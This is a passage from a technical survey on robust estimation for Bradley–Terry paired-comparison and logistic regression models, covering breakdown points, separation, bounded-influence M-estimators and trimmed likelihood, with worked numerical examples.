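With 1,000 original comparisons and $x=10{,}000$, the coefficient is at most 0.07. In the general proof, one such pair lies far out along each covariate's axis. A model with an intercept could avoid a large loss on these points if its decision boundary passed close to all of them, but it would then misclassify some original observation just as badly.

Croux and colleagues illustrated the collapse with a data set of 39 observations, in which the volume and rate of a breath predict whether blood vessels in the fingers constrict. The fitted slopes were 5.22 and 4.63. They added one observation with constriction present and both covariates equal to $s$, and varied $s$. Large positive values hardly changed the fit, because the model already predicted constriction there. As $s$ became strongly negative, both slopes went to zero, and the share of correctly classified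 observations fell to nearly 50%, about what guessing achieves. Giving zero weight to observations with outlying covariates almost removed the effect.

Collapse is also harder to notice than explosion, because the standard errors grow without limit only when the estimates explode. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) describes a further consequence of collapse, which is that outliers in a relevant covariate can make a variable selection procedure miss that covariate if the penalty sets small coefficients to exactly zero.

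This attack does not work in an ordinary Bradley–Terry design, where the covariates are only $+1$, $-1$ and 0. Because $x$ cannot grow, two extra results cannot outweigh 300, and collapse requires the number of bad results to grow in proportion to the number of good ones, as in the table. Items with few comparisons are still vulnerable. If a newcomer has won three of four comparisons against equally rated opponents, its estimated advantage over them is 1.10. Flipping one win to a loss reduces that to zero, and flipping a second makes it $-1.10$, however many comparisons the rest of the league has played.

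### When one result decides whether scores are finite

Ford's condition for finite scores requires that, for every split of the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) turns this into a check on a directed graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. The scores are finite exactly when every item can be reached from every other by following arrows. If no two items can reach each other, the separation is complete, and the model gives every recorded result probability 1. If the separation is quasi-complete, only some results get probability 1.

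One of their examples has four teams. Teams $a$ and $b$ have beaten each other once, as have $c$ and $d$, and $a$ has beaten $c$. Every team has at least one win and one loss, but neither $c$ nor $d$ has beaten $a$ or $b$, so $a$ and $b$ are estimated to be infinitely stronger than $c$ and $d$.

A sixth game, in which $d$ beats $b$, completes the cycle $a\to c\to d\to b\to a$ and makes the scores finite. By symmetry, $a$ and $d$ have equal scores, as do $b$ and $c$. Team $a$ played three games, all against teams whose scores are lower by the same gap $u$, and won two, so $3\sigma(u)=2$ and $u=\log 2\approx0.69$. If the scorer wrongly records the sixth game as a win for $b$, all arrows between the two groups point the same way and the gap is infinite again.

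Win probabilities show the damage better than the infinite gap does. Butler and Whelan summarize a team by its average fitted probability of beating each of the others, which exists even under separation. With the correct record, $a$ and $d$ tie for first at 0.61. After the flip, $a$ rises to 0.83 and $d$ falls to joint last at 0.17. The error is serious, but it comes from having only six games for four teams, and an equally small number of finite scores would be nearly as fragile.

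Separation often arises without any errors in the data. With the true scores of the running example and only 10 comparisons per pair, A wins all 20 of its comparisons with probability $0.881^{10}\times0.982^{10}\approx23\%$. In that case, the infinite score results from the model and a small sample alone.

### How many bad pairs trimmed likelihood withstands

Trimmed likelihood fits the model to the $k$ of $n$ observations that give the highest likelihood. The main theorem about its breakdown concerns explosion under replacement and relies on a property called fullness. A set of loss terms is $d$-full if, for any $d of them and any level, there is a bounded region of the parameter space outside which at least one of the $d$ losses exceeds that level.

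In *About Regression Estimators with High Breakdown Point*, Vandev and Neykov prove the connection by counting. Suppose that $n-k$ observations are bad. The $k$ good ones have a finite total loss $C$ at the original estimate, so the trimmed minimum is at most $C$. Any $k$ observations that the method keeps include at least $2k-n$ good ones. If $2k-n\ge d$, moving the parameters far enough away gives at least one of those good observations a loss greater than $C$. The minimizing parameters therefore stay within a fixed region, whatever the bad observations are.

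It remains to find $d$. Let $\mathcal N(X)$ be the largest number of observations that some change in the parameters leaves completely unaffected. Neykov and Müller, in *Breakdown Point and Computation of Trimmed Likelihood Estimators in Generalized Linear Models*, report that the losses of a grouped logistic regression are $(\mathcal N(X)+1)$-full, and that the breakdown point is

$$\frac1n\min\{\,n-k+1,\;k-\mathcal N(X)\,\}.$$

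The best choice of $k$ is about halfway between $\mathcal N(X)$ and $n$, and gives a breakdown point of $\lfloor(n-\mathcal N(X)+1)/2\rfloor/n$. In *Application of the d-fullness technique for breakdown point study*, Dimova and Neykov (2004) obtain the same value as a lower bound on the breakdown point for a skewed version of the logistic curve.

The theorem treats each group of outcomes with the same covariates as one observation and requires at least one success and one failure in every original group. For paired comparisons, a group is all the results between two items, and each item must have beaten the other at least once. Vandev and Neykov explicitly exclude single outcomes, and the running example shows why. If trimming can remove 14 single comparisons from the clean data, the trimmed likelihood is highest when it removes all 14 of A's losses or, equally, all 14 of C's wins, and either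 choice produces an infinite score even though the data contain no errors.

In a comparison graph with $n$ compared pairs, $\mathcal N(X)$ is the largest number of pairs that a change in the scores can leave unaffected, excluding changes that shift every item equally. A pair is unaffected when both its items move by the same amount. The fewest pairs are affected when the items are divided into two groups and one group shifts as a block, which changes only the pairs that join the groups. The smallest number of pairs whose removal disconnects the graph is its minimum cut, $\lambda$. Hence $\mathcal N(X)=n-\lambda$, and the best breakdown point is $\lfloor(\lambda+1)/2\rfloor/n$.

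In a comparison of six evenly matched items, A to F, each of the 15 pairs is compared 100 times. Isolating one item means cutting its five pairs, so $\lambda=5$ and $\mathcal N(X)=10$. The best $k$ is 13, and the breakdown point is 3 pairs out of 15, or 20%. If the records falsely show F winning every comparison with three of its opponents, the trimmed fit keeps those three pairs and the ten that do not involve F. It drops F's two genuine pairs, so F's score is infinite. With only two false pairs, any 13 pairs include at least one genuine pair in which F lost about half the time, so F's score stays finite.

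Neykov and Müller's example shows the same threshold. It has nine groups of vaccination results, with $\mathcal N(X)=6$ and $k=8$, so the breakdown point is 2/9. They replaced one group with $u$ failures and no successes. As $u$ rose from 10 to 1,000, the average change in the maximum-likelihood coefficients grew from 0.15 to 1.11, while the average change in the trimmed coefficients stayed at 0.07. With two such groups, the average change in the trimmed coefficients also grew, from 0.07 to 0.67.

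The guarantee for comparison data is modest. In the triangle of the running example, $\lambda=2$, so one bad pair can be enough to cause breakdown. This fits the earlier finding that the faulty pair in a triangle cannot be identified. A tree has $\lambda=1$ and is also unprotected. In a full league of 53 items, $\lambda=52$ and the breakdown point is 26 pairs out of 1,378, or 1.9%. These 26 pairs match one item with half of its opponents. If the errors are scattered over the league, far more of them may do little harm. *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* records the same complaint about two-way tables, where bad data in most of one row count as a breakdown of the whole table. The bound also does not cover random flips that affect every pair, because every observation is then contaminated.

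### Results for other estimators

The minimum cut also limits the breakdown point when outcomes are numerical, such as point differences. Mizera and Müller (1999), in *Breakdown points and variation exponents of robust M-estimators in linear models*, study linear models in which the covariates are fixed and only the outcomes can be wrong, which is the right assumption for a schedule of games. No estimator that shifts along with the data can have a breakdown point above $\lfloor(N-\mathcal N(X)+1)/2\rfloor/N$, where $N$ now counts single observations. M-estimators whose loss grows very slowly, like $\log(1+u^2)$, reach this limit. Least absolute deviations and Huber's loss generally have lower breakdown points, at most about a quarter in a regression with an intercept and a slope.

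For paired comparisons, however, least absolute deviations attains the general limit on any comparison graph, as does Huber's loss. By Mizera and Müller's theorem, least absolute deviations can break down only if, for some set of scores, the score gaps of the bad comparisons add up to at least as much as those of the good ones. On a vertical scale of scores, each comparison spans the gap between its two items. If the bad comparisons span at least as much in total, then at least as many bad comparisons as good ones cross some height. All comparisons that cross a given height form a cut of the graph, so the bad ones make up at least half of some cut, which is the general limit. With 300 point differences spread equally over three pairs, the breakdown point is one third.

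None of this carries over to wins and losses, because the upper limit relies on adding arbitrary amounts to the outcomes, and a loss can only be changed to a win.

Estimators that minimize a divergence between the data and the model have a more attractive guarantee. Roy, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic Breakdown Point Analysis for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators*, prove that the density power divergence estimator with tuning constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 has an asymptotic breakdown point of at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, regardless of the number of parameters. For $\alpha=0.5$ this is one third. The proof assumes that the bad data move to where the model's probability goes to zero, and that the model loses all overlap with the true distribution as its parameters approach the boundary.

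Neither condition can hold when there are only two outcomes. If A beats B with probability 0.88, even contamination consisting entirely of B wins overlaps with the model by 0.12. As the fitted margin goes to infinity, the model puts all its probability on A, and its overlap with the true distribution is 0.88. The theorem therefore gives no breakdown point for Bradley–Terry data, although the estimator may still be robust in other senses.

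*Robust estimation in generalized linear models based on the normal quantiles* (Valdora and Yohai, 2026) gives a lower bound on the breakdown point of an M-estimator with a bounded loss when outcomes are binary. The bound is near one half when the outcome 0 is rare and falls to zero as it becomes common. The derivation assumes that the loss on every nonzero outcome rises to its maximum as the fitted mean approaches its upper limit. This holds for a fixed Poisson count, which becomes improbable in that limit, but a win becomes certain and its loss falls to zero. With this corrected, the general formula gives a negative bound for single wins and losses, which guarantees nothing. The formula also assumes that moving the parameters in any direction affects every observation, which is never true of a comparison design with three or more items.

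### Breakdown of a ranking

Many users of Bradley–Terry scores care mostly about the order of the items, which cannot go to infinity as the scores can. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the single breakdown point with a function. For each $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the function gives the smallest share of contamination that can change the order of at least a share $\delta$ of all item pairs. The paper combines complete rankings into a single ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with them on average, but the definition also suits a ranking by scores. In the running example, when contamination can only reverse results, the function for maximum likelihood equals 44/300 for $\delta$ up to one third and 87/300 above that.

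The function distinguishes serious fragility from harmless fragility. In one example with four items, less than 5% contamination could reverse more than half of the pairs. In another, nearly all the data agreed on everything except the order of two neighbouring items, so a small attack could swap those two, but larger changes required much more contamination. The Chatbot Arena leaderboard, whose leader changed after two votes were removed, is a case of the second kind. Goibert and colleagues propose merging items that the data barely distinguish into ties. An attacker then gains little by reversing a near-tie, because the published ranking already lists those items as tied.

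Werner (2021), in *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems*, defines breakdown for scores computed from features as a change of sign in every nonzero coefficient, at which point the predicted order may reverse completely. An earlier definition for classifiers, by Zhao and colleagues, requires only that the new coefficient vector be at least 90 degrees from the old one. Werner shows that such a change can leave the ranking unaffected. For example, three items with features $(5,0.2)$, $(6,0.3)$ and $(1,0.1)$ have the same order under the coefficients $(0.1,2)$ and $(0.2,-1)$, although the angle between the two vectors exceeds 90 degrees.

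Werner's results concern items with numerical responses, where the method compares every item with every other, so one bad item corrupts all its pairs. With a single feature and a loss that counts misordered pairs, reversal requires that fewer than half of the pairs consist of two good items. If a share $c$ of the items is bad, this happens when $(1-c)^2<\tfrac12$, or $c>29.3\%$. With an unbounded convex loss and a fixed number of features, a fixed number of extreme items is enough to cause breakdown, so the breakdown point tends to zero as the data grow.

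## Bounded-influence M-estimators

Infinite scores are a poor guide to robustness when outcomes are wins and losses. A more practical aim is to limit how far a moderate number of wrong results can move finite scores. Bounded-influence M-estimators do this by changing the likelihood equation. Maximum likelihood sets the sum of $(y-p)x$ over all comparisons to zero, where $y-p$ is the residual and $x$ records which two items met. The robust versions multiply each residual by a weight $w$, which is small for results that are improbable under the model, and subtract a correction term $b$:

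$$\sum_k\big[w_k\,(y_k-p_k)-b_k\big]\,x_k=0.$$

### Why clipping needs a correction

Victoria-Feser takes the weights from a rule that Eva Cantoni proposed in 1999. The rule uses the Pearson residual $r=(y-p)/\sqrt{pq}$, with $q=1-p$, which measures how many standard deviations a result is from its expected value. When the two scores differ by a margin $m$, an upset has a Pearson residual of size $e^{m/2}$, which is 1 for an even match, 2.7 at a margin of 2 and 7.4 at a margin of 4. Huber clipping keeps residuals up to size $c$ unchanged and shrinks larger ones to $c$, so the weight is $w=\min(1,c/|r|)$. With $c=1.345$, the usual value in linear regression, clipping shrinks the residual of every upset at a margin above 0.59.

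Clipping alone biases the estimate even on unlimited, error-free data, because it treats genuine upsets as partly false. Suppose A beats B in 88% of comparisons. In the estimating equation for the margin, A's wins contribute $0.88\,q$ and B's wins, once clipped, contribute $-0.12\,c\sqrt{pq}$. These terms cancel at a margin of 3.39, where A's win probability is 97%, but the true margin is 1.99.

The correction term removes this bias by subtracting what the weighted residual would average under the model. Let $w_1$ be the weight that a comparison gets if the first-named item wins, and $w_0$ the weight if it loses. Then

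$$b=\mathbb E[w\,(y-p)]=pq\,(w_1-w_0).$$

Every term in the estimating equation now has mean zero at the true scores, whichever two items met. Künsch, Stefanski and Carroll call this property conditional Fisher consistency in *Conditionally Unbiased Bounded Influence Estimation in General Regression Models, with Applications*. Ordinary Fisher consistency requires only that the terms have mean zero when also averaged over the covariates. A correction based on that weaker condition would depend on how often each pair meets, which the Bradley–Terry model does not specify.

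### With two outcomes, only the pair can be discounted

Suppose that a comparison contributes $\psi(y,m)\,x$ to the estimating equation, for any function $\psi$ whatever. Conditional Fisher consistency requires

$$p\,\psi(1,m)+q\,\psi(0,m)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\psi(1,m)}{q}=-\frac{\psi(0,m)}{p}.$$

Call the common value $a(m)$. A win then contributes $a(m)\,q=a(m)(1-p)$ and a loss contributes $-a(m)\,p=a(m)(0-p)$, so in both cases

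$$\psi(y,m)\,x=a(m)\,(y-p)\,x.$$

This is the likelihood term multiplied by a factor that does not depend on who won. The proof uses only the fact that there are two outcomes. The factor may vary from pair to pair for reasons other than the margin. If the method ignores the order in which the items are named, then $a(m)=a(-m)$. Bianco, Boente and Chebi (2019) give the same form for one large family of estimators in *Penalized robust estimators in logistic regression with applications to sparse models*.

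These estimators therefore cannot downweight an upset more than an expected result in the same pair. Clipping reduces the weight of upsets, and the correction then reduces the weight of expected results in the same proportion. Only the margin weight $a(m)$ remains from the original design, and it determines how fast the method discounts lopsided comparisons.

When the comparison graph has no cycles, maximum likelihood fits every pair's win rate exactly. Each pair's residuals then sum to zero, so the same scores solve the estimating equation for any $a(m)$. The robust estimators can therefore differ from maximum likelihood only when the graph has cycles, which is also when errors can leave a visible misfit.

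For Huber clipping, substituting the correction term gives $a=q\,w_1+p\,w_0$. Let $p$ now be the favourite's win probability, and let $c\ge1$. The favourite's wins have Pearson residuals of at most 1, so $w_1=1$. An upset has a residual of size $\sqrt{p/q}$, so $w_0=\min(1,c\sqrt{q/p})$. Hence

$$a(m)=q+\min\big(p,\;c\sqrt{pq}\big).$$

In the running example, the fitted step $s$ from A to B solves

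$$a(s)\,[88-100\,\sigma(s)]+a(2s)\,[78-100\,\sigma(2s)]=0$$

when the records reverse 20 of A's wins over C. With $c=1.345$ the solution is 1.37, compared with 1.13 for maximum likelihood. At this solution the weights are 0.74 for A–B and 0.38 for A–C, so a missing win against C counts about half as much as one against B. The fit moves towards A's record against B and away from its record against C.

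The gain depends on where the errors are. The next table repeats the calculation for other sets of flips. The true margin between A and B is 2.

| Flipped results | A–B margin, maximum likelihood | A–B margin, Huber clipping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 | 1.99 |
| 20 of A's wins over C | 1.13 | 1.37 |
| 10 of the stronger item's wins in every pair | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| 20 of A's wins over B | 0.86 | 0.80 |

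In the last row the robust estimator does slightly worse than maximum likelihood because it discounts the A–C comparisons, which are correct in this case, and so gives the incorrect A–B records more weight in estimating the A–B margin. The influence function at the true scores shows the same effect, with clipping reducing the influence of one A–C flip on the A–B margin from 0.071 to 0.030 but raising that of one A–B flip from 0.083 to 0.090. Bounded influence protects against false results in lopsided pairs, so an analyst who expects errors mostly between close rivals has little reason to use it.

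### The Künsch–Stefanski–Carroll estimator

Künsch, Stefanski and Carroll published their estimator in 1989. It first shifts the residual and then clips it to lie between $-k$ and $k$, with the shift chosen so that the result averages zero. In logistic regression the shift has a closed form. If the favourite's win probability $p$ is at most $k$, the shift is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the shift is $q(1-k/p)$, after which an upset contributes $-k$ and an expected result contributes $kq/p$. The margin weight follows at once:

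$$a=\min(1,\;k/p).$$

This discount is mild because $p$ is at least one half. If $k$ is the same for every pair, even the most lopsided comparison keeps at least half the weight of an even match.

Künsch and colleagues, however, let the level $k$ vary, setting it to $b/\sqrt{x^\top B^{-1}x}$, where $b$ is now a tuning constant and the matrix $B$ is the average of the squared contributions. In a comparison graph, $x^\top B^{-1}x$ is proportional to an effective resistance, so the method clips hardest where the gap between two items is least certain. In the corrupted example, the fitted step is 1.19 with a common $k$ of one half or less, and rises to about 1.29 when $k$ varies and the tuning is as tight as possible.

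Under the design's optimality theorem, no other conditionally Fisher-consistent estimator with the same bound on influence, measured relative to the estimator's own precision, has a uniformly smaller covariance matrix. The theorem concerns efficiency for a given bound on a single observation's influence, and doesn't guarantee the smallest error when 7% of the records are wrong.

Künsch and colleagues tested the estimator on the 39 observations of breathing and constricted blood vessels that Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck later used to show how slopes can shrink toward zero. Two observations dominate the maximum-likelihood fit, and without them the data are nearly separated. At one setting, the estimator gave slopes of 5.27 and 4.67, close to the maximum-likelihood values. The same clipping without the correction gave 9.13 and 8.09. Künsch and colleagues said that the uncorrected version seemed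 more robust and that they could not explain why.

The margin weight suggests an explanation. A clipped upset contributes $-k$ with or without the correction, which only reduces the contribution of an expected result from $q$ to $kq/p$. Omitting the correction therefore gives expected results more weight relative to upsets and inflates every margin, as in the example where 1.99 became 3.39. When outliers have compressed the margins, this inflation looks like robustness, but it would also occur on clean data.

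### Bianco and Yohai's bounded deviance

Daryl Pregibon proposed in 1982 to limit each observation's loss. The loss in question is the deviance $d$, the negative log-probability of the recorded result. Ana Bianco and Víctor Yohai added the missing correction in 1996. Their estimator minimizes the sum over comparisons of

$$\rho(d)+G(p)+G(q),\qquad G(t)=\int_0^t\rho'(-\log u)\,du,$$

where $\rho$ is a bounded, nondecreasing function. The terms in $G$ don't depend on who won. Differentiating with respect to the margin gives the familiar form, with

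$$a(m)=q\,\rho'(-\log p)+p\,\rho'(-\log q).$$

The derivative $\rho'$ thus acts as the weight $w$. Maximum likelihood is the case $\rho(d)=d$, which is unbounded. Bianco and colleagues point out that least squares, which minimizes $\sum(y-p)^2$, is the case $\rho(d)=1-e^{-d}$, and that the density power divergence estimators also belong to the family.

Bounding the loss creates a new problem. An upset at an infinite margin now has a finite cost, so the minimum may lie at infinity even when maximum likelihood gives finite scores. Croux and Haesbroeck (2003), in *Implementing the Bianco and Yohai estimator for logistic regression*, showed that a suitable $\rho$ prevents this, so that the robust estimate exists exactly when the maximum-likelihood estimate does. Their choice has the derivative

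$$\rho'(d)=\begin{cases}e^{-\sqrt c}&\text{if } d\le c,\\ e^{-\sqrt d}&\text{if } d>c.\end{cases}$$

The slow decay of $e^{-\sqrt d}$ makes this work. Suppose all the scores are multiplied by a growing factor $t$. An upset with margin $tM$ raises the objective at a rate that shrinks roughly like $e^{-\sqrt{tM}}$. An expected result with margin $t\mu$ lowers the objective, but its rate also contains the factor $q$, so it shrinks roughly like $e^{-t\mu-\sqrt{t\mu}}$. For large $t$ the upset always has the larger effect, however small $\mu$ is. The minimum is therefore finite if every direction of expansion has at least one upset, which is the condition for finite maximum-likelihood scores. For Bradley–Terry data that condition is Ford's, so an undefeated item still has an infinite score under the repaired estimator. The R implementation by Croux, Haesbroeck and Yohai, *R/BYlogreg.R*, uses $c=0.5$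 by default and prints "Explosion" when the coefficients diverge to infinity.

The next table gives the margin weights of the three designs, each relative to its value for an even match. The last row is the fitted step in the example with 20 flips between A and C.

| | Huber clipping, $c=1.345$ | Künsch–Stefanski–Carroll, $k=0.5$ for every pair | Bianco–Yohai with the Croux–Haesbroeck loss, $c=0.5$ |
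|---|---|---|---|
| Margin 1 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Margin 2 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Margin 4 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Margin 6 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Fitted step | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.28 |

Of the three, Huber clipping reduces the pull of an upset fastest as the margin grows. At large margins its weight $a(m)$ falls like $e^{-m/2}$, so the pull, $a(m)\,p$, goes to zero and the estimator is redescending, although under the Huber loss it is named after, an observation's pull never declines. Under the Künsch–Stefanski–Carroll estimator with a fixed $k$, the pull of a clipped upset is $k$ at any margin.

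### Misclassified outcomes in simulations

The best evidence in this group on misclassified outcomes comes from Victoria-Feser's simulations, which use ordinary logistic regression. *Robust Logistic Regression for Binomial Responses* (Victoria-Feser, 2000), a longer version of the 2002 article, shows that misclassified outcomes can bias maximum likelihood estimates even though their influence is bounded for given covariates.

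The intercept and the two covariate coefficients were either $(2,3,1)$ or $(-2,1,3)$, and the samples had 50 or 100 observations. Victoria-Feser also tried samples of 25 but found every estimator too unstable, with maximum-likelihood errors of up to 150 even on clean data. She compared maximum likelihood with Huber clipping, the Künsch–Stefanski–Carroll estimator and a version of Huber clipping with extra covariate weights, all three tuned to 85% efficiency.

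Reversing 1% of the outcomes was enough to affect the maximum likelihood estimates when the coefficients were $(-2,1,3)$ or there were only 50 observations. In those settings the robust estimators stayed stable with up to 4% of outcomes reversed, although in the worst case they tolerated no more than 3%. With coefficients $(2,3,1)$ and 100 observations, all four methods behaved alike.

That contrast is odd because the two settings are equivalent after exchanging the outcomes 0 and 1, reversing the signs of the covariates and swapping their order. Random flips should affect both equally on average, so the difference probably comes from the particular covariate values that the simulation drew. If so, robustness to flips in samples of this size depends heavily on the design, as it does in a comparison graph.

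The clipping was also much looser than in the running example. For samples of 100, Victoria-Feser set the Huber constant at $3.4\sqrt3\approx5.9$, which leaves every upset at a margin below 3.5 unclipped. With that constant, the estimate for the corrupted running example would be the maximum-likelihood value of 1.13. The simulations support light clipping as protection against a few flips at very large margins, but we can't infer from them how tighter clipping would perform.

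Victoria-Feser also found that contamination lowered the estimated standard errors, and that 1% was enough to affect those of maximum likelihood. In the Bradley–Terry model, this happens because flips shrink the margins, and smaller margins make each comparison appear more informative. In the running example, the 20 flips cut the A–C gap from 3.96 to 2.25 and its reported standard error from 0.37 to 0.24, so the estimate is wrong by about seven of its own standard errors.

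### Extra weights for extreme covariates

When scores depend on features, weighting comparisons by their margin doesn't bound their influence. Suppose two responses have equal rewards but differ by 100 units in length, and the length coefficient is zero. The margin is 0, so the comparison isn't downweighted. Whichever response wins, the comparison contributes a term of magnitude 50 to the estimating equation for the length coefficient under maximum likelihood or Huber clipping.

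The usual remedy is a second weight that depends only on $x$. Bianco and colleagues describe weights that decrease as a comparison gets farther from a robust centre of the covariates. Victoria-Feser weights by $\sqrt{x^\top Q^{-1}x}$, where $Q$ resembles the matrix $B$ above. Such weights need no correction term, because multiplying an unbiased term by a number that doesn't depend on the outcome leaves it unbiased. The Künsch–Stefanski–Carroll estimator needs no separate weight, since its clipping level falls as $x$ grows.

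In Victoria-Feser's simulations with extreme covariate values, the version with covariate weights was the most resistant overall. It withstood at least 3% of such values, or 3% of them together with 3% of flips. The choice of estimator can also change conclusions on real data. In a survey of 135 expectant mothers about how they planned to feed their babies, the coefficient for the age at which a mother left education was 0.17 under maximum likelihood, 0.38 with Huber clipping and 0.83 with covariate weights added. Only the last two were significant. Victoria-Feser preferred the fit with covariate weights but conceded that there was no definite answer.

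These weights help much less in a model with one score per item, because the only comparisons that stand out are those of items with few results. If a newcomer's four comparisons all get the same reduced weight, the reduction cancels out of the equation for the newcomer's score, and one false result distorts that score as much as before.

### Use with paired comparisons

The theory and most of the examples come from ordinary logistic regression, but some work on paired comparisons uses related losses. *Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2014) applies Huber's loss to the difference between a recorded preference $Y_{ij}$ and the score gap $s_i-s_j$. This is equivalent to giving each comparison its own error term and penalizing the sum of the terms' absolute values, which makes most of the terms exactly zero. The model is linear, so the proof above does not cover it and its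 scores are not log-odds.

*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) comes closer. It cites Bianco and Yohai for robust alternatives to the log-likelihood loss, and fits scores with both the squared loss and the log-likelihood loss. For the squared loss, the margin weight is $a(m)=2pq$, which falls like $e^{-m}$, faster than any weight in the table. The squared loss gives a step of 1.59 in the corrupted running example. But Yamasaki studied a different problem, in which the logistic curve has the wrong shape. The simulated data contain no false results, and the tests on football, baseball and tennis do not measure resistance to them.

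According to R Documentation's *glmRob.cubif*, the R routine for the Künsch–Stefanski–Carroll bounded-influence estimator accepts either single outcomes or counts of successes and failures. The two forms are equivalent for maximum likelihood but not for a robust estimator, because the proof that $a$ cannot depend on the result holds only when there are two possible outcomes. A total over 100 comparisons has 101 possible values, so an estimator can discount a total for being far from its expected value.

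With $c=1.345$ and the correction term, Huber clipping of the three pair totals leaves a step of 1.79 after the 20 flips between A and C, compared with 1.37 for clipping of single results. A's total against C lies 12 standard deviations below its fitted value and gets a weight of 0.11, while the other two totals keep their full weight. Clipping totals doesn't help with the other flips in the earlier table. When the 20 flips are between A and B, or spread over all pairs, no total is far enough from its fitted value to be clipped, so the scores are practically the same as under maximum likelihood. With preference data for language models, there is rarely a choice between clipping totals and clipping single results, since most pairs of responses are compared only once.

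## Trimmed likelihood

Clipping keeps every comparison in the fit and reduces the weight of some. Trimmed likelihood keeps only $h$ of the $n$ comparisons, where the analyst sets $h$, and chooses them together with the scores to make the likelihood as high as possible:

$$\max_{s}\;\max_{|S|=h}\;\sum_{k\in S}\log\sigma(m_k),$$

where $m_k$ is the signed margin of comparison $k$ under the scores $s$. For any given scores, the best subset consists of the $h$ results with the highest fitted probabilities, so algorithms alternate between fitting the scores and reselecting the subset.

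### From trimmed squares to trimmed likelihood

Trimmed likelihood comes from least trimmed squares, which Peter Rousseeuw proposed in the mid-1980s and which fits a regression to the $h$ observations with the smallest squared residuals. In 1990 Neyko Neykov and Plamen Neytchev replaced the squared residuals with negative log-likelihoods, which extended the method to any model with a likelihood. The two methods coincide when the errors are normal (Neykov, 2025, *Robust Statistical Modeling in Regression Settings via Trimming*).

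Ali Hadi and Alberto Luceño in 1997, and Vandev and Neykov in 1998, independently added weights. Let $d_{(1)}\le d_{(2)}\le\dots\le d_{(n)}$ be the deviances of the comparisons, sorted from the best fit to the worst. The weighted estimator minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{h}w_i\,d_{(i)}(s),\qquad w_i\ge0,\; w_h>0.$$

If every weight is 1, the estimator is the trimmed likelihood estimator, and if $h=n$ as well, it is the maximum likelihood estimator. If only $w_h$ is positive, the estimator minimizes the $h$-th smallest deviance, which generalizes Rousseeuw's least median of squares.

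Trimming does not bias a linear regression with symmetric errors, because the large positive and negative errors it removes balance out. Čížek (2004), in *General Trimmed Estimation*, identifies this symmetry as the main extra condition that trimming needs. Exponentially distributed lifetimes do not satisfy it. Müller, Szugat and colleagues (2015), in *Influence functions of trimmed likelihood estimators for lifetime experiments*, show that trimmed likelihood then amounts to averaging the lifetimes after removing only the longest ones. By their formula, trimming 10% of clean data lowers the estimated mean lifetime by 26%. Wins and losses also lack this symmetry unless the items are evenly matched, because the less likely result is always a win for the weaker item.

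### What trimming does to the running example

In the corrupted data, C has 22 recorded wins over A, of which 20 are false. These are the least probable results, so a method that drops 20 comparisons drops 20 of these wins. The method cannot distinguish false wins from genuine ones, but this doesn't affect the fit because all 22 records are identical. A is left with 78 wins and 2 losses against C, and the fitted step is 1.95, close to the true value of 2.

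On the clean data, the same amount of trimming is a disaster. The next table compares three ways to drop 20 comparisons.

| Dropped from the clean data | Records left (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Log-likelihood | Fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 of A's losses, 6 of C's wins over B | 88–0, 88–6, 98–0 | −22.3 | A infinitely high |
| All 14 of C's wins, 6 of B's wins over A | 88–6, 88–0, 98–0 | −22.3 | C infinitely low |
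| C's 2 wins over A, 9 upsets from each other pair | 88–3, 88–3, 98–0 | −26.5 | Both steps 3.42 |

Dropping 20 comparisons at random would leave a log-likelihood of about −78 and a step of about 1.98. The trimmed criterion instead ranks the two subsets with an infinite score higher.

Smaller amounts of trimming also distort the clean fit.

| Comparisons dropped | Steps, corrupted data | Steps, clean data |
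|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 2.13 |
| 10 | 1.44 | 3.23 and 2.04 |
| 20 | 1.95 | infinite |
| 30 | 3.21 and 2.03 | infinite |

Where the table gives two steps, either can be the larger one. Once the method has dropped all of C's wins over A, it drops upsets from whichever step it has fitted as larger, which makes that step larger still. An analyst therefore needs a good estimate of the number of false results, because even a small overestimate can distort the fit.

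Dropping the right number of comparisons can still fail to remove the errors, depending on which pairs they affect. If the 20 flips instead affect A's wins over B, the best subset drops all 14 of C's wins, all genuine, and only 6 of B's 32 recorded wins over A. C's score is then infinitely low, and the margin between A and B is 0.96, hardly better than the 0.86 from maximum likelihood. If 10 flips affect each pair and the method drops 30 comparisons, the fitted steps are 3.24 and 1.32, although the true steps are equal.

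The simulations in *A General Family of Trimmed Estimators for Robust High-dimensional Data Analysis* (2016) cover the favourable case. They used logistic regression with 200 features and flipped the labels of the observations with the largest margins, up to a tenth of the sample. A trimmed fit had lower errors than the standard lasso (which penalizes large coefficients) and two robust versions of it. When margins are this large, almost every upset is a flipped label, so trimming rarely removes a genuine result. The simulations do not show how the method handles flips between close rivals.

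### Čížek's objection

Čížek (2006), in *Trimmed Likelihood-based Estimation in Binary Regression Models*, argues that ordinary trimming is unsuitable for binary outcomes because it induces separation. The problem does not go away with more data. Suppose the scores are at their true values and the method drops every result whose probability is below some cutoff. Take a pair in which the favourite wins with probability $p$ and the underdog's probability, $q=1-p$, is below the cutoff. The favourite's wins push the margin up with an average force of $p\cdot q$. Upsets would push it down with the same average force, $q\cdot p$, but the method has dropped them. The net push is

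$$pq\,\big[\mathbf 1(\text{expected results kept})-\mathbf 1(\text{upsets kept})\big]=pq>0,$$

so the fit moves away from the true scores. The push vanishes only if the method treats both results of a pair alike.

Čížek allows one exception, for data with many observations at each covariate value. An analyst can then trim whole groups of results.

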